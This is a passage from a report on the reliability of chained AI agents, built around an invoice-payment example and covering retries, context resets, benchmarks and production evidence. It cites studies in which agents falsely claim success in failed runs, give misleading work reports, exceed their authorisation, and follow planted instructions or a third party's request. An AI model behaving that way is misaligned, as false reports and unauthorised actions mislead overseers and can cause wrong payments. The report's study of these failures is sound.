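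Shen and colleagues came close to this design. They took 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight fresh runs. They resumed each failed run from many intermediate points, with the conversation and files restored to that point, averaging 331 continuations per run. They then compared the chance of success from each point with that of a fresh start on the remaining budget. In a calculation from recorded runs, restarting once a fresh start looked clearly better raised expected success from 44 to 57 per cent. Real restarts confirmed the advantage.

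On such tasks, a fresh start can work better than continuing. But only 21 of the 150 tasks fell in this middle range. The resumed runs also kept both the agent's conversation and its wrong edits, so the comparison can't show which one caused the harm.

### Changing what the model reads after a failure

Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into models' histories and found that these errors made later answers worse. Larger models coped better with long histories, but size did not protect them from the errors, even above 200 billion parameters. Removing the old turns helped. Models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected, so this kind of contamination may be a smaller problem for many current agents.

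*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines the effect of a single failed tool call. Six small models chose among four candidate calls, one of which would fail. On average, they gave the failing call a probability of 6 per cent before the attempt and 54 per cent after the harness recorded it with its error message. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement changed little, and the presence of the call's text accounted for 83 per cent of the effect.

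Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry, but deleting failed calls made repetition much worse in Gumaan's test of complete runs. The share of the agent's failed calls that exactly repeated earlier failures was 31 per cent when the harness kept the failed call and 80 per cent when it deleted it. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so it made the same mistake again when given the same context. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered repeats to 16 per cent, and using software to block the exact text of failed calls lowered them to 8 per cent.

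The model didn't solve more tasks with either change. Telling it not to repeat failed calls did raise its success rate, from 42 to 58 per cent, but had no clear effect on repetition. The test used 24 tasks and one model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models a company would normally use. The copying effect was also weaker in the larger models of each family, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current large models. The problem with greedy decoding applies at any model size, because the same input gives the same output.

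*AgentRewind*, the system that returns an agent to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong, provides a test with a larger model. Its developers took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had failed the same requirement five times in a row. Agents that carried on from there recovered in 8 per cent of cases, and agents that could rewind recovered in 30 per cent. They also removed one part of the system at a time, on 82 long engineering tasks:

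| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full *AgentRewind* | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but keeps the old conversation | 65.9% |
| Never rewinds | 62.2% |
| Rewinds without a note | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Keeping the old conversation lowered performance by 22 percentage points, as we would expect from contamination. But that conversation also described file changes that the rewind had undone, and this mismatch may have caused some of the loss. Rewinding without a note was worse than never rewinding. It gave the model much the same input as before, and because these agents used greedy decoding, the model was likely to respond in much the same way.

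The last row matters most for the invoice chain. If the harness clears the context after the payment step, the payment has still been made, but the model's context no longer shows it. The harness therefore needs to add a list of completed actions from its own records to the cleared context.

### Asking the model to check itself

The harness can ask the model to find a mistake instead of removing the mistake itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. It also describes work in which the results of running code, search engines or calculators helped models correct errors. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that models became less accurate when someone challenged their answers.

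Models have improved a lot since then, but the distinction still seems useful. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their own answers did not fully remove the effect of earlier mistakes. If the harness reports that €1,340 doesn't appear anywhere in the email, the model has a specific error to correct. Merely asking whether the amount is right signals doubt without identifying an error, so the model may change a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

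Good feedback doesn't guarantee that an agent will recover. *Wink* (2026), a study of automatic course corrections for coding agents, examined a sample of runs that had not recovered. In 37 per cent of them, the agent had ignored the correction.

### Choosing what to do after a failure

For the invoice chain, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | What the model reads next | A suitable case |
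|---|---|---|
| Retry in place | Everything so far, with the error | The accounting system rejects a date format |
| Clear the context | The original input and the completed actions | The agent has searched the wrong supplier's contracts for ten steps |
| Keep a short failure note | The same, with a brief account of what failed | A check finds that the extracted amount isn't in the email |
| Change the method | Different evidence, or input for another tool or model | Fresh attempts at the same scan keep failing |
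| Stop | Nothing | The contract has two possible readings |

A failure note should contain whatever makes the next attempt different. *FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training coding agents, starts its note with the fact that the last attempt failed and the files are back in their original state. It then gives the error messages, the failed tests and a shortened copy of the rejected solution, which the agent may keep, revise or discard. Gumaan's results suggest leaving that copy out for a small model, but a coding agent may need part of it. For an invoice, the note could state that the previous total failed the check against the email, without repeating the wrong total.

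A fresh start also throws away good work. In *AgentRewind*'s tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts completed 70.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 78.7 per cent for agents that carried on. Agents that rewound only part of the way completed 83.1 per cent. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops coding runs that look likely to fail and passes their partial edits to a new attempt. This raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent, whereas restarting without the edits raised it to 66.8 per cent. The extra attempts used 20.5 to 43.8 per cent more tokens.

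Stopping an attempt before it has clearly failed is riskier. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that the benefit depends heavily on how well the replacement would do. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm stops 90 per cent of the failing runs but also 10 per cent of the good ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, the change in the overall success rate is:

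0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

At p = 0.8 the alarm adds 35 percentage points. At p = 0 it costs five, although it is exactly as accurate.

An alarm that is even 90 per cent accurate may be hard to build. After the first 20,000 tokens of a run, the monitors that Srinivasan and colleagues tested were no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. When the researchers replayed recorded runs under a shared token limit, letting the first attempt finish solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting in 216 of 224 comparisons. A harness should therefore usually wait for a failed check or a clear loop before it restarts a run.

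Clearing the context can't make a model succeed at a task that is beyond it. Jain and Vedam tested this approach on four programming tasks on which GPT-5.6 Luna had succeeded only once in 40 earlier attempts. When the model produced three malformed tool calls in a row, the harness deleted the conversation but kept the edited files. None of the 20 runs under this rule succeeded, compared with one of 20 ordinary runs, and the average cost rose by 56.7 per cent. The tasks were so hard that the test had little chance of finding a benefit. The model also made one further attempt at each task, with clean files and all the failed solutions for reference, and all four attempts failed.

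*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and it recommends capping repair attempts. Harder problems probably take longer anyway, so the difference doesn't prove that stopping early would lose no successful recoveries. But in the first mix of tasks above, a third attempt succeeds 8 per cent of the time, so the company pays for about twelve third attempts for every extra task solved.

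Further attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass an imperfect check. Suppose the model can never read a certain scan correctly, and the check misses one in ten wrong amounts, independently each time. If the harness makes up to three attempts and stops when an amount passes, it has a 27 per cent chance of accepting a wrong one. For any field that goes into the payment, it seems sensible to allow only one fresh attempt, with a failure note, before turning to another source or a person.

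## Do stronger models make chains reliable without this engineering?

When an agent fails on the same contracts however often it retries, a company can wait for a better model instead of adding more safeguards around the current one. Models have improved fast enough to make this a serious option. If the next model can read the blurred scans, stay within its limits and detect its own mistakes, retries, fallbacks and checks may turn out to be needed only temporarily.

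### What newer models do better

The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon at 50 per cent success rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is rough, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

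These models' horizons at 50 per cent success seem much longer than the few minutes an accountant needs to process an invoice, but a company can't pay bills with a chain that is right half the time. Horizons shrink quickly at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model had a constant chance of failing per minute, the 80 per cent horizon would be about an hour and a half. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that there are no data at 95 or 99 per cent, the success rates an unattended payment chain would need. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's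 chart predicted.

Newer models also break fewer constraints. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Some of the best evidence that stronger models make chains reliable comes from repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* had each model attempt 507 business tasks twenty times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of single attempts and solved 47.5 per cent of the tasks all twenty times. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, was fairly close on single attempts, at 57.4 per cent, but solved only 17.6 per cent of the tasks every time. The stronger model nearly always gets a large set of tasks right, and a company could identify those tasks and automate them first.

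Newer releases were not always better on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4 per cent of single attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 61.9 per cent and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 58.3 per cent. In 96 per cent of Opus 5's failures, the main problem was that it hadn't recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup.

The most capable model may not be the most consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of hard programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 on 9. Each model earned full marks in fewer than 27 per cent of its runs.

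### An unclear error and a colleague's request

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models, including some from autumn 2026, on 618 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps. It ran each task in its original form and then with everyday problems added, one at a time and all together.

In one version, a request to change something returned a server error that didn't reveal whether the change had gone through, much like a payment that times out. In another, someone other than the user asked for a change to the task. For example, the user had chosen a new password, and an acquaintance emailed the agent to use a different one. The remaining two problems were instructions planted in a record and a suggestion to make changes in an app that the task didn't involve. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed:

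| Model | No problems | Unclear error | Another person's request | All four problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8 | 91.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 79.1 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4 | 76.7 | 24.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0 | 28.9 | 32.2 | 18.9 |

The second column of figures is the best evidence so far that stronger models can do some of the harness's work. Fable 5.1 and Astra lost almost none of their successes to the unclear error, while the weakest model in the table lost two-fifths. But doing well on ordinary tasks didn't guarantee doing well after the error. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Opus 5 when nothing went wrong, but did much worse than it after the error.

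The other columns show the opposite pattern. The five best models on the original tasks lost an average of 47 percentage points when all four problems were present, and the five weakest lost about 25. The weaker models had lower scores to begin with, and they also came across the misleading messages less often because they read fewer of the records. GPT-6 Astra, which never exceeded its authority in OpenAI's test, completed only 65.2 per cent of tasks when a text suggested changes in an app outside the task.

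Several strong models did better when tasks included all four problems than when they included only the other person's request, perhaps because several odd messages made the models more suspicious. Extra attempts helped little. Given four tries at each task with all four problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44 per cent of the tasks at least once.

Strong models also still mostly claim success when they fail. In its failed runs, Fable 5.1 claimed success 62 per cent of the time with no added problems and 82 per cent with all four. Lia and Dipta designed the problems themselves and ran Fable 5.1, Astra and Gemini only once per task, but similar problems occur in ordinary office work. If a colleague in sales emails the invoice chain to ask for a payment to a different account, the model may well treat the request as legitimate. A payment tool that accepts only the account on file would block the payment.

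### Fifteen models over two years

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

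Each task ran five times under identical conditions, with random sampling switched off for models that allow it. Further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults. The researchers grouped their twelve measures into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied in all models, with little progress |
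| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Near the ceiling for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but weak at identifying the runs that failed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

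The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months, the score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both.

The measure of outcome consistency needs some care. For each task it is:

consistency = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

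A model gets a consistency score of 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five therefore sees its consistency on that task fall from 1 to 0.04. Some of the low scores may come from tasks that newer models have only begun to solve. This could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

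Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, while the order of an agent's actions and the variation in its costs make up another two-ninths. An accountant doesn't care whether the chain looked up the supplier or the contract first, so the flat trend is weaker evidence about correct payments than it looks. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, success fell by about 31 percentage points when the standard tightened from one success in five runs to five in five. But the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between single-attempt and all-five ranks. The more accurate model is therefore usually the more reliable one, though neither may be reliable enough.

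According to Rabanser and colleagues, capability alone makes a model reliable only if the model is never wrong. Of two equally accurate models that make mistakes, one that fails on every credit note is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because the company can send all credit notes to a person.

Confidence scores could in principle identify those random failures. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task. Recent Claude models' ratings were closer to their actual success rates. On τ-bench, however, dropping the runs with the lowest ratings barely raised accuracy for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An invoice chain that sent only its low-confidence cases to the accountant would miss many errors.

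### Tools that stay broken

The near-perfect scores for handling faults seem to conflict with an experiment by Iannillo and colleagues that used their collection of developer reports. They built a program called MCP-Injector that sits between an agent and its tools and causes faults in the proportions found in those reports. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, each attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. They repeated each task three times under each of three conditions (no injector, an idle injector and an active one), for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model graded the results.

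The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the fault injector off to 3.23 with it on. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1 per cent against 95.6 per cent for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was also there without faults.

These results come from severe conditions. Permanent faults made up 91.3 per cent of the mix, and explicit permanent errors alone made up nearly two-thirds. The researchers call the mix a stress profile because developers report problems that persist. The injector made the conditions harsher still. It drew a fault at the first tool call of a run and, if the fault was permanent, applied it to every later call to every tool. In the invoice chain, the supplier database, the contract archive and the accounting system would all fail together and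 stay down for the rest of the run.

No agent can complete such a run properly, and the best response is to say so. Yet one agent that reported it couldn't reach a map search and offered to try another approach scored zero, while another that converted units from memory without calling any tool scored 9.3 for completion. The drop to 3.23 therefore reflects how much the tasks depended on their tools as well as how well the agents coped. The scoring also gave the larger model little chance to show better judgement. The estimated difference between the models was close to zero, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a substantial advantage for either.

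Rabanser and colleagues injected much milder faults. Their stated rate was 20 per cent of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the injector itself then retried each affected call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. The chance that a call reached the agent as a failure was:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

About one call in fifty failed from the agent's point of view. Because the injector made a new random draw for each call, retrying nearly always worked.

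| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that failed | About 2% | All of them, in most runs |
| Duration | One call | The rest of the run |
| Type of fault | 90% explicit errors | 71% explicit errors |
| Models | 15 commercial models | Two open-weight models from one family |
| Scoring | The task succeeded or failed | A grade from 0 to 10 |
| Share of the normal result kept | Nearly all on τ-bench, most on GAIA | 40% |

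Both findings can be true because agents easily get past a brief, visible error but do badly when every tool stays down. Most questions about the invoice chain fall between these two cases, such as what happens when one tool breaks and another could replace it. ToolMaze tested that case, and larger models improved far less in recovery than in ordinary task success.

A model's size is a crude measure of its strength. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the success rate per step rose with parameter count, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size accounted for about an eighth of the variation. No model reached a perfect rate on any nontrivial task. Average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

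Several of these results are already dated. The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The two models in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment were far weaker than the leading commercial ones even when the study appeared. Lia and Dipta's figures for the unclear error suggest that repeating the experiment with current models would show better recovery, at least from errors the agent can see.

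### Does the surrounding software matter more?

Iannillo and colleagues suggest that the framework, the ready-made software that runs the agent's loop, matters more than model size. LangChain's agents lost the least under faults, while agents in the other two frameworks lost 0.93 and 0.84 points more. The p-values for these differences were 0.048 and 0.074, without correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers call this result suggestive.

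The comparison also has a built-in bias. After a failure, the benchmark's own framework switched to a different tool 68 per cent of the time. The other tools were broken too, so switching, though often sensible, exposed its agents to 8.6 faults per run through the additional calls, compared with about two for the other frameworks.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that scores depended more on the model than on the framework. Each model's score varied by at most two or three points across three frameworks, while average scores ranged from 63 for the weakest models to 75 for the strongest. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, are from an earlier generation. One explanation for the small differences between frameworks is that popular ones do much the same thing. All three frameworks in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment pass the error to the model and let it decide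 whether to retry. Switching between them does not add an idempotency key or a check of the amount against the email.

Software that does add something can make a larger difference, though it doesn't always help. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models writing engineering programs in a single pass with the same models in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. There were 102 combinations of model and task, with five attempts at each:

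| Harness | More successes than in a single pass | Fewer successes |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | 41 | 12 |
| OpenHands | 31 | 18 |

With only five attempts, some of these changes are luck, but luck alone would probably have produced about as many losses as gains.

In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde argue most strongly that reliability depends more on the software around a model than on the model itself. At Salesforce, the business software company where they work, 86 per cent of containers (packaged programs running on shared machines) used less than a fifth of the processor capacity they had requested. Sharma and Hegde wanted an agent to lower these requests. For each service, it had to find out which of several conflicting configuration files set the requested capacity, choose a new value and write the change.

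They first put the rules in the prompt. Every unusual service needed another instruction or exception, and the prompt grew without making the agent much more reliable. They then divided the work among several agents, switched to newer models and added reviewing agents, but the same input could still produce different plans.

They solved this by taking the calculation away from the model. One agent now investigates a service's configuration and reports it in a fixed format. A conventional program then calculates the new values by integer linear programming, which finds the best whole-number solution under given constraints. The program always gives the same result for the same input. Another agent writes the change, which is then checked by builds, tests and validation scripts.

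Sharma and Hegde describe the improvement as dramatic but give no failure rates. They also changed several things at once and don't name the models they tried, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the solver and how much from the checks. A model still did the hardest part, working out which file counts.

Dividing the work between a model and ordinary code still makes sense for invoices. A model has to read the email and find the relevant clause in the contract, but ordinary code can compare the amount with the agreed price, add up the tax and subtract earlier payments without arithmetic errors. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress on the benchmarks to code interpreters, verification and harnesses. If he is right, some of what looks like a stronger model is this same kind of engineering, already done by the developer.

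### How much a better model saves

The retry formula from earlier, though optimistic about second attempts, allows a rough comparison. Suppose the harness detects 80 per cent of failures and allows one retry per step. In a chain of six steps, the number of wrong invoices per thousand would be:

| Success rate of each step | No retries | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 265 | 70 |
| 98% | 114 | 26 |
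| 99% | 59 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 6 | 1 |

A company with a 95 per cent model would do better to add detection and retries than to switch to a 98 per cent model. Doing both would leave 26 wrong invoices per thousand. Detection and retries remove roughly three-quarters or more of the failures at every level of model accuracy, but they prevent 195 wrong invoices per thousand with the weakest model and only five with the strongest. With the strongest model, the false alarms may cost more than the checks save. As models improve, a company can reasonably drop some of its checks on reading and formatting, starting with those that rarely find a real error.

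A team should be slower to drop the protection around payments, because some payment faults don't depend on the model. Li's proof that checking alone can't prevent duplicate payments applies to a model of any strength, so the accounting system will still need an idempotency key.

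## Why a successful demonstration says little about production

Companies often decide how far to trust a chain after watching it work. Suppose a vendor gives the invoice chain a supplier's email, and a minute later the accounting system shows one correct payment. This proves that the model can read such an invoice, that the tools work together and that current technology can handle every step.

One success is enough for some work. OpenAI describes the examples in a set of case studies on scientific research with GPT-5, which include new results, as "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample. This selection matters little to a scientist, because a result that experts can check is useful however many attempts failed before it. A chain of agents that processes payments also has to handle future invoices correctly, and the conditions of a demonstration make that hard to judge.

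### How a demonstration differs from daily work

The vendor may have selected the run. If a chain succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts, a vendor who records five has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one successful recording. The demonstration is then evidence about pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, but the company needs every run to succeed.

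The input is usually familiar too. The vendor has probably tried the sample invoice many times while writing the prompt. The company's real mail also contains credit notes, two invoices in one attachment and reminders for bills it has already paid. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real programming sessions, describes a failure on unfamiliar input. An agent reviewed its work at the developer's request and reported that all ten tasks were complete. The program then failed when the developer tried to add an extra IP address, because the database had no column for one.

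During a demonstration, every tool usually works. The supplier database responds at once, the contract archive's password is valid, and no other run is using the accounting system. Under these conditions the chain never needs its retries, fallbacks or reconciliation, so the audience can't tell whether they work.

During a demonstration, a developer is also there to help. If the chain confuses two suppliers called Weber, the presenter can reword the request and try again, and the new wording alone can change the outcome. In production, nobody does this for an invoice that arrives at night. Even experts often steer agents this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports on the company's internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed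 successfully.

The audience mostly judges the output by how it looks. They read a polite message saying that invoice 4471 is paid, and few of them open the accounting system to check the amount and bank account against the original email. The message would look just as good if the agents had paid €1,340 on an invoice for €1,840.

Finally, the demonstration includes few runs. Even if the vendor picked the invoices at random and checked every payment, five runs would probably not reveal a fault that affects one invoice in fifty.

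### How many clean runs it takes

If a chain fails with probability q on each run and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs at 95 per cent confidence, we set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for q:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twenty clean runs, q is about 0.14. In other words, a chain that fails on 14 per cent of invoices would still produce a flawless series of twenty about once in twenty tries. For larger numbers of runs, 3 divided by n is a good approximation. The last column below shows what each limit would mean for a company with 10,000 runs a day:

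| Clean runs, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These are upper limits rather than estimates, so a chain with twenty clean runs may be far more than 86 per cent reliable, but the company has no evidence of that yet. It needs about 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and even a 1 per cent rate would mean 100 wrong invoices a day at this volume.

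If one run in the series fails, the company needs about 470 runs to support the same claim of a failure rate below 1 per cent. A vendor that discards the failed series and starts a new one without changing the chain is still selecting which runs to show. If the vendor has fixed the fault, a new series is fair, but the earlier clean runs no longer count in full because they came from a different version.

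### When the test invoices differ from the live ones

These limits hold only if the test runs are like a random sample of live runs. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's invoices are credit notes, the chain gets every credit note wrong, and the vendor's 300 test invoices contain none. The 300 clean runs then show only that the chain fails on less than about 1 per cent of ordinary invoices. The live failure rate could be as high as:

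0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

That is almost 600 failures a day at 10,000 runs, six times the limit in the table. Testing another thousand ordinary invoices would hardly help, because they contain no information about credit notes. Choosing invoices at random from the company's own mail would help much more, though a sample of twenty would still have a 36 per cent chance of containing no credit note. A sample of 300 would contain about fifteen.

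Repeating the same few invoices also provides weaker evidence than running the same number of different ones. Agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, so thirty runs on each of ten invoices are closer to ten independent observations than to 300. And last year's mail can't include a supplier who joins next month or reflect later changes to the accounting system.

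The limits also hold only if someone notices every failure. If the audience catches only half of them, twenty runs with no observed failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, and it takes about 600 such runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent.

### Runs that wrongly report success

An audience that relies on the agent's closing message can miss many failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 public runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which uses software to compare the final state of the system with the required one. The agents came from eight model families and failed in 1,730 runs. In 36 per cent of these failures, the closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that had not taken place. Advani classified the messages by their wording, and a human check of 200 agreed with the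 classification in 91.5 per cent of cases.

Agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of failed runs on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that an independent check discourages false claims, but Advani couldn't rule out other explanations because only one set of tasks had such a check. The rate of false claims also varied by model, from 13 per cent of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

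In the airline tests, the agents succeeded in 1,404 of 1,797 runs, or 78 per cent. An audience that believed the agents' false claims of success would have counted about 1,580, or 88 per cent, and missed nearly half the failures.

When agents failed a task in AppWorld's simulated apps and gave an outcome, they reported success 75.8 per cent of the time. That figure covers four older model families, including GPT-4o, and only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure.

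Asking another model to judge the run may not help much. Advani tested five judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like a human audience, the judges took confident closing language as evidence of success, and giving them the full task specification barely helped. When each method could send 10 per cent of runs to a person, a simple classifier trained on word patterns caught 72 per cent of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13 per cent. But half of the classifier's alarms were false, and its accuracy fell sharply when it moved between airline and retail tasks. For an invoice, comparing the payment record with the email is a better test than using a judge or a classifier.

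Studies from the autumn of 2026 found similar problems. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

An agent's report can also be misleading when most of its work is good. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". An audience at a demonstration would have seen the tests pass, but the agent had uploaded the code to a different place from the one the request was tracking, so the work never arrived.

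### What teams report from deployment

Teams that run agents every day seem to know that a successful demonstration isn't enough. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Reliability was the leading development challenge, and 74 per cent of the 31 systems with evaluation data relied on people to check the output.

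Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. Instead, they compared versions on live users, collected feedback and watched the system in operation. Some had little choice, because in their field it takes a long time to find out whether an answer was right. For example, a team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns about mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

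Many teams got unreliable agents into production by restricting them. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can read a live system but not change it, agents whose changes pass through a test environment first, and engineers who approve each suggested action. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow instead of letting the agent plan freely. Success in such a deployment is therefore evidence about the agent together with its restrictions and reviewers. A company that copies another's successful invoice chain without the accountant who approves the payments is running a different system.

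The survey covers only agents that reached pilot or production use, mostly within the researchers' professional networks, so it can't show how many promising demonstrations never reached that stage. The AI Accelerator Institute cites a March 2026 survey of 650 technology leaders in which 78 per cent had at least one agent pilot running and 14 per cent had scaled one up. Costs, legal reviews or pilots that had only recently begun could explain much of the difference, so the gap is weak evidence about reliability.

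Some of the most detailed recent figures come from a company that builds the models. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The average hides large differences between kinds of work:

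| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Watching an agent monitor a training run would have left a good impression but given little basis for predicting how it would do on the other two tasks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

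Task selection also affects these figures. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give to agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work. A company could sensibly do the same with its invoices, but the success rate would then apply only to the selected work.

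Benchmarks have some of the same weaknesses as demonstrations. Naam points out that they favour clear-cut tasks, because software has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong. From internal data at OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 and nine minutes respectively. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time that the benchmark allows a generally skilled programmer. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's correction for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Adjusting for a tenfold difference in timing would still leave the benchmark figures three to four times as long.

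### The readmission rate that looked right

Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why its a context problem* describes a failure that would have looked good in a demonstration. A user at a healthcare organisation asked a data agent how many of its Medicare Advantage members with heart failure had returned to hospital within 30 days over the past year. Medicare is American public health insurance, mainly for older people. Members choose Original Medicare or Medicare Advantage, which have different rules.

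The member data came from two systems that named the plans differently. One listed "MedicareAdvantage" and "OriginalMedicare", with subdivisions, and the other listed "Advantage" and "Traditional". When the agent combined the two, it used the one label they shared and wrote a database query for everyone whose plan type was "Medicare". The query ran without an error and returned the matching rows. The agent then presented a plausible percentage to one decimal place.

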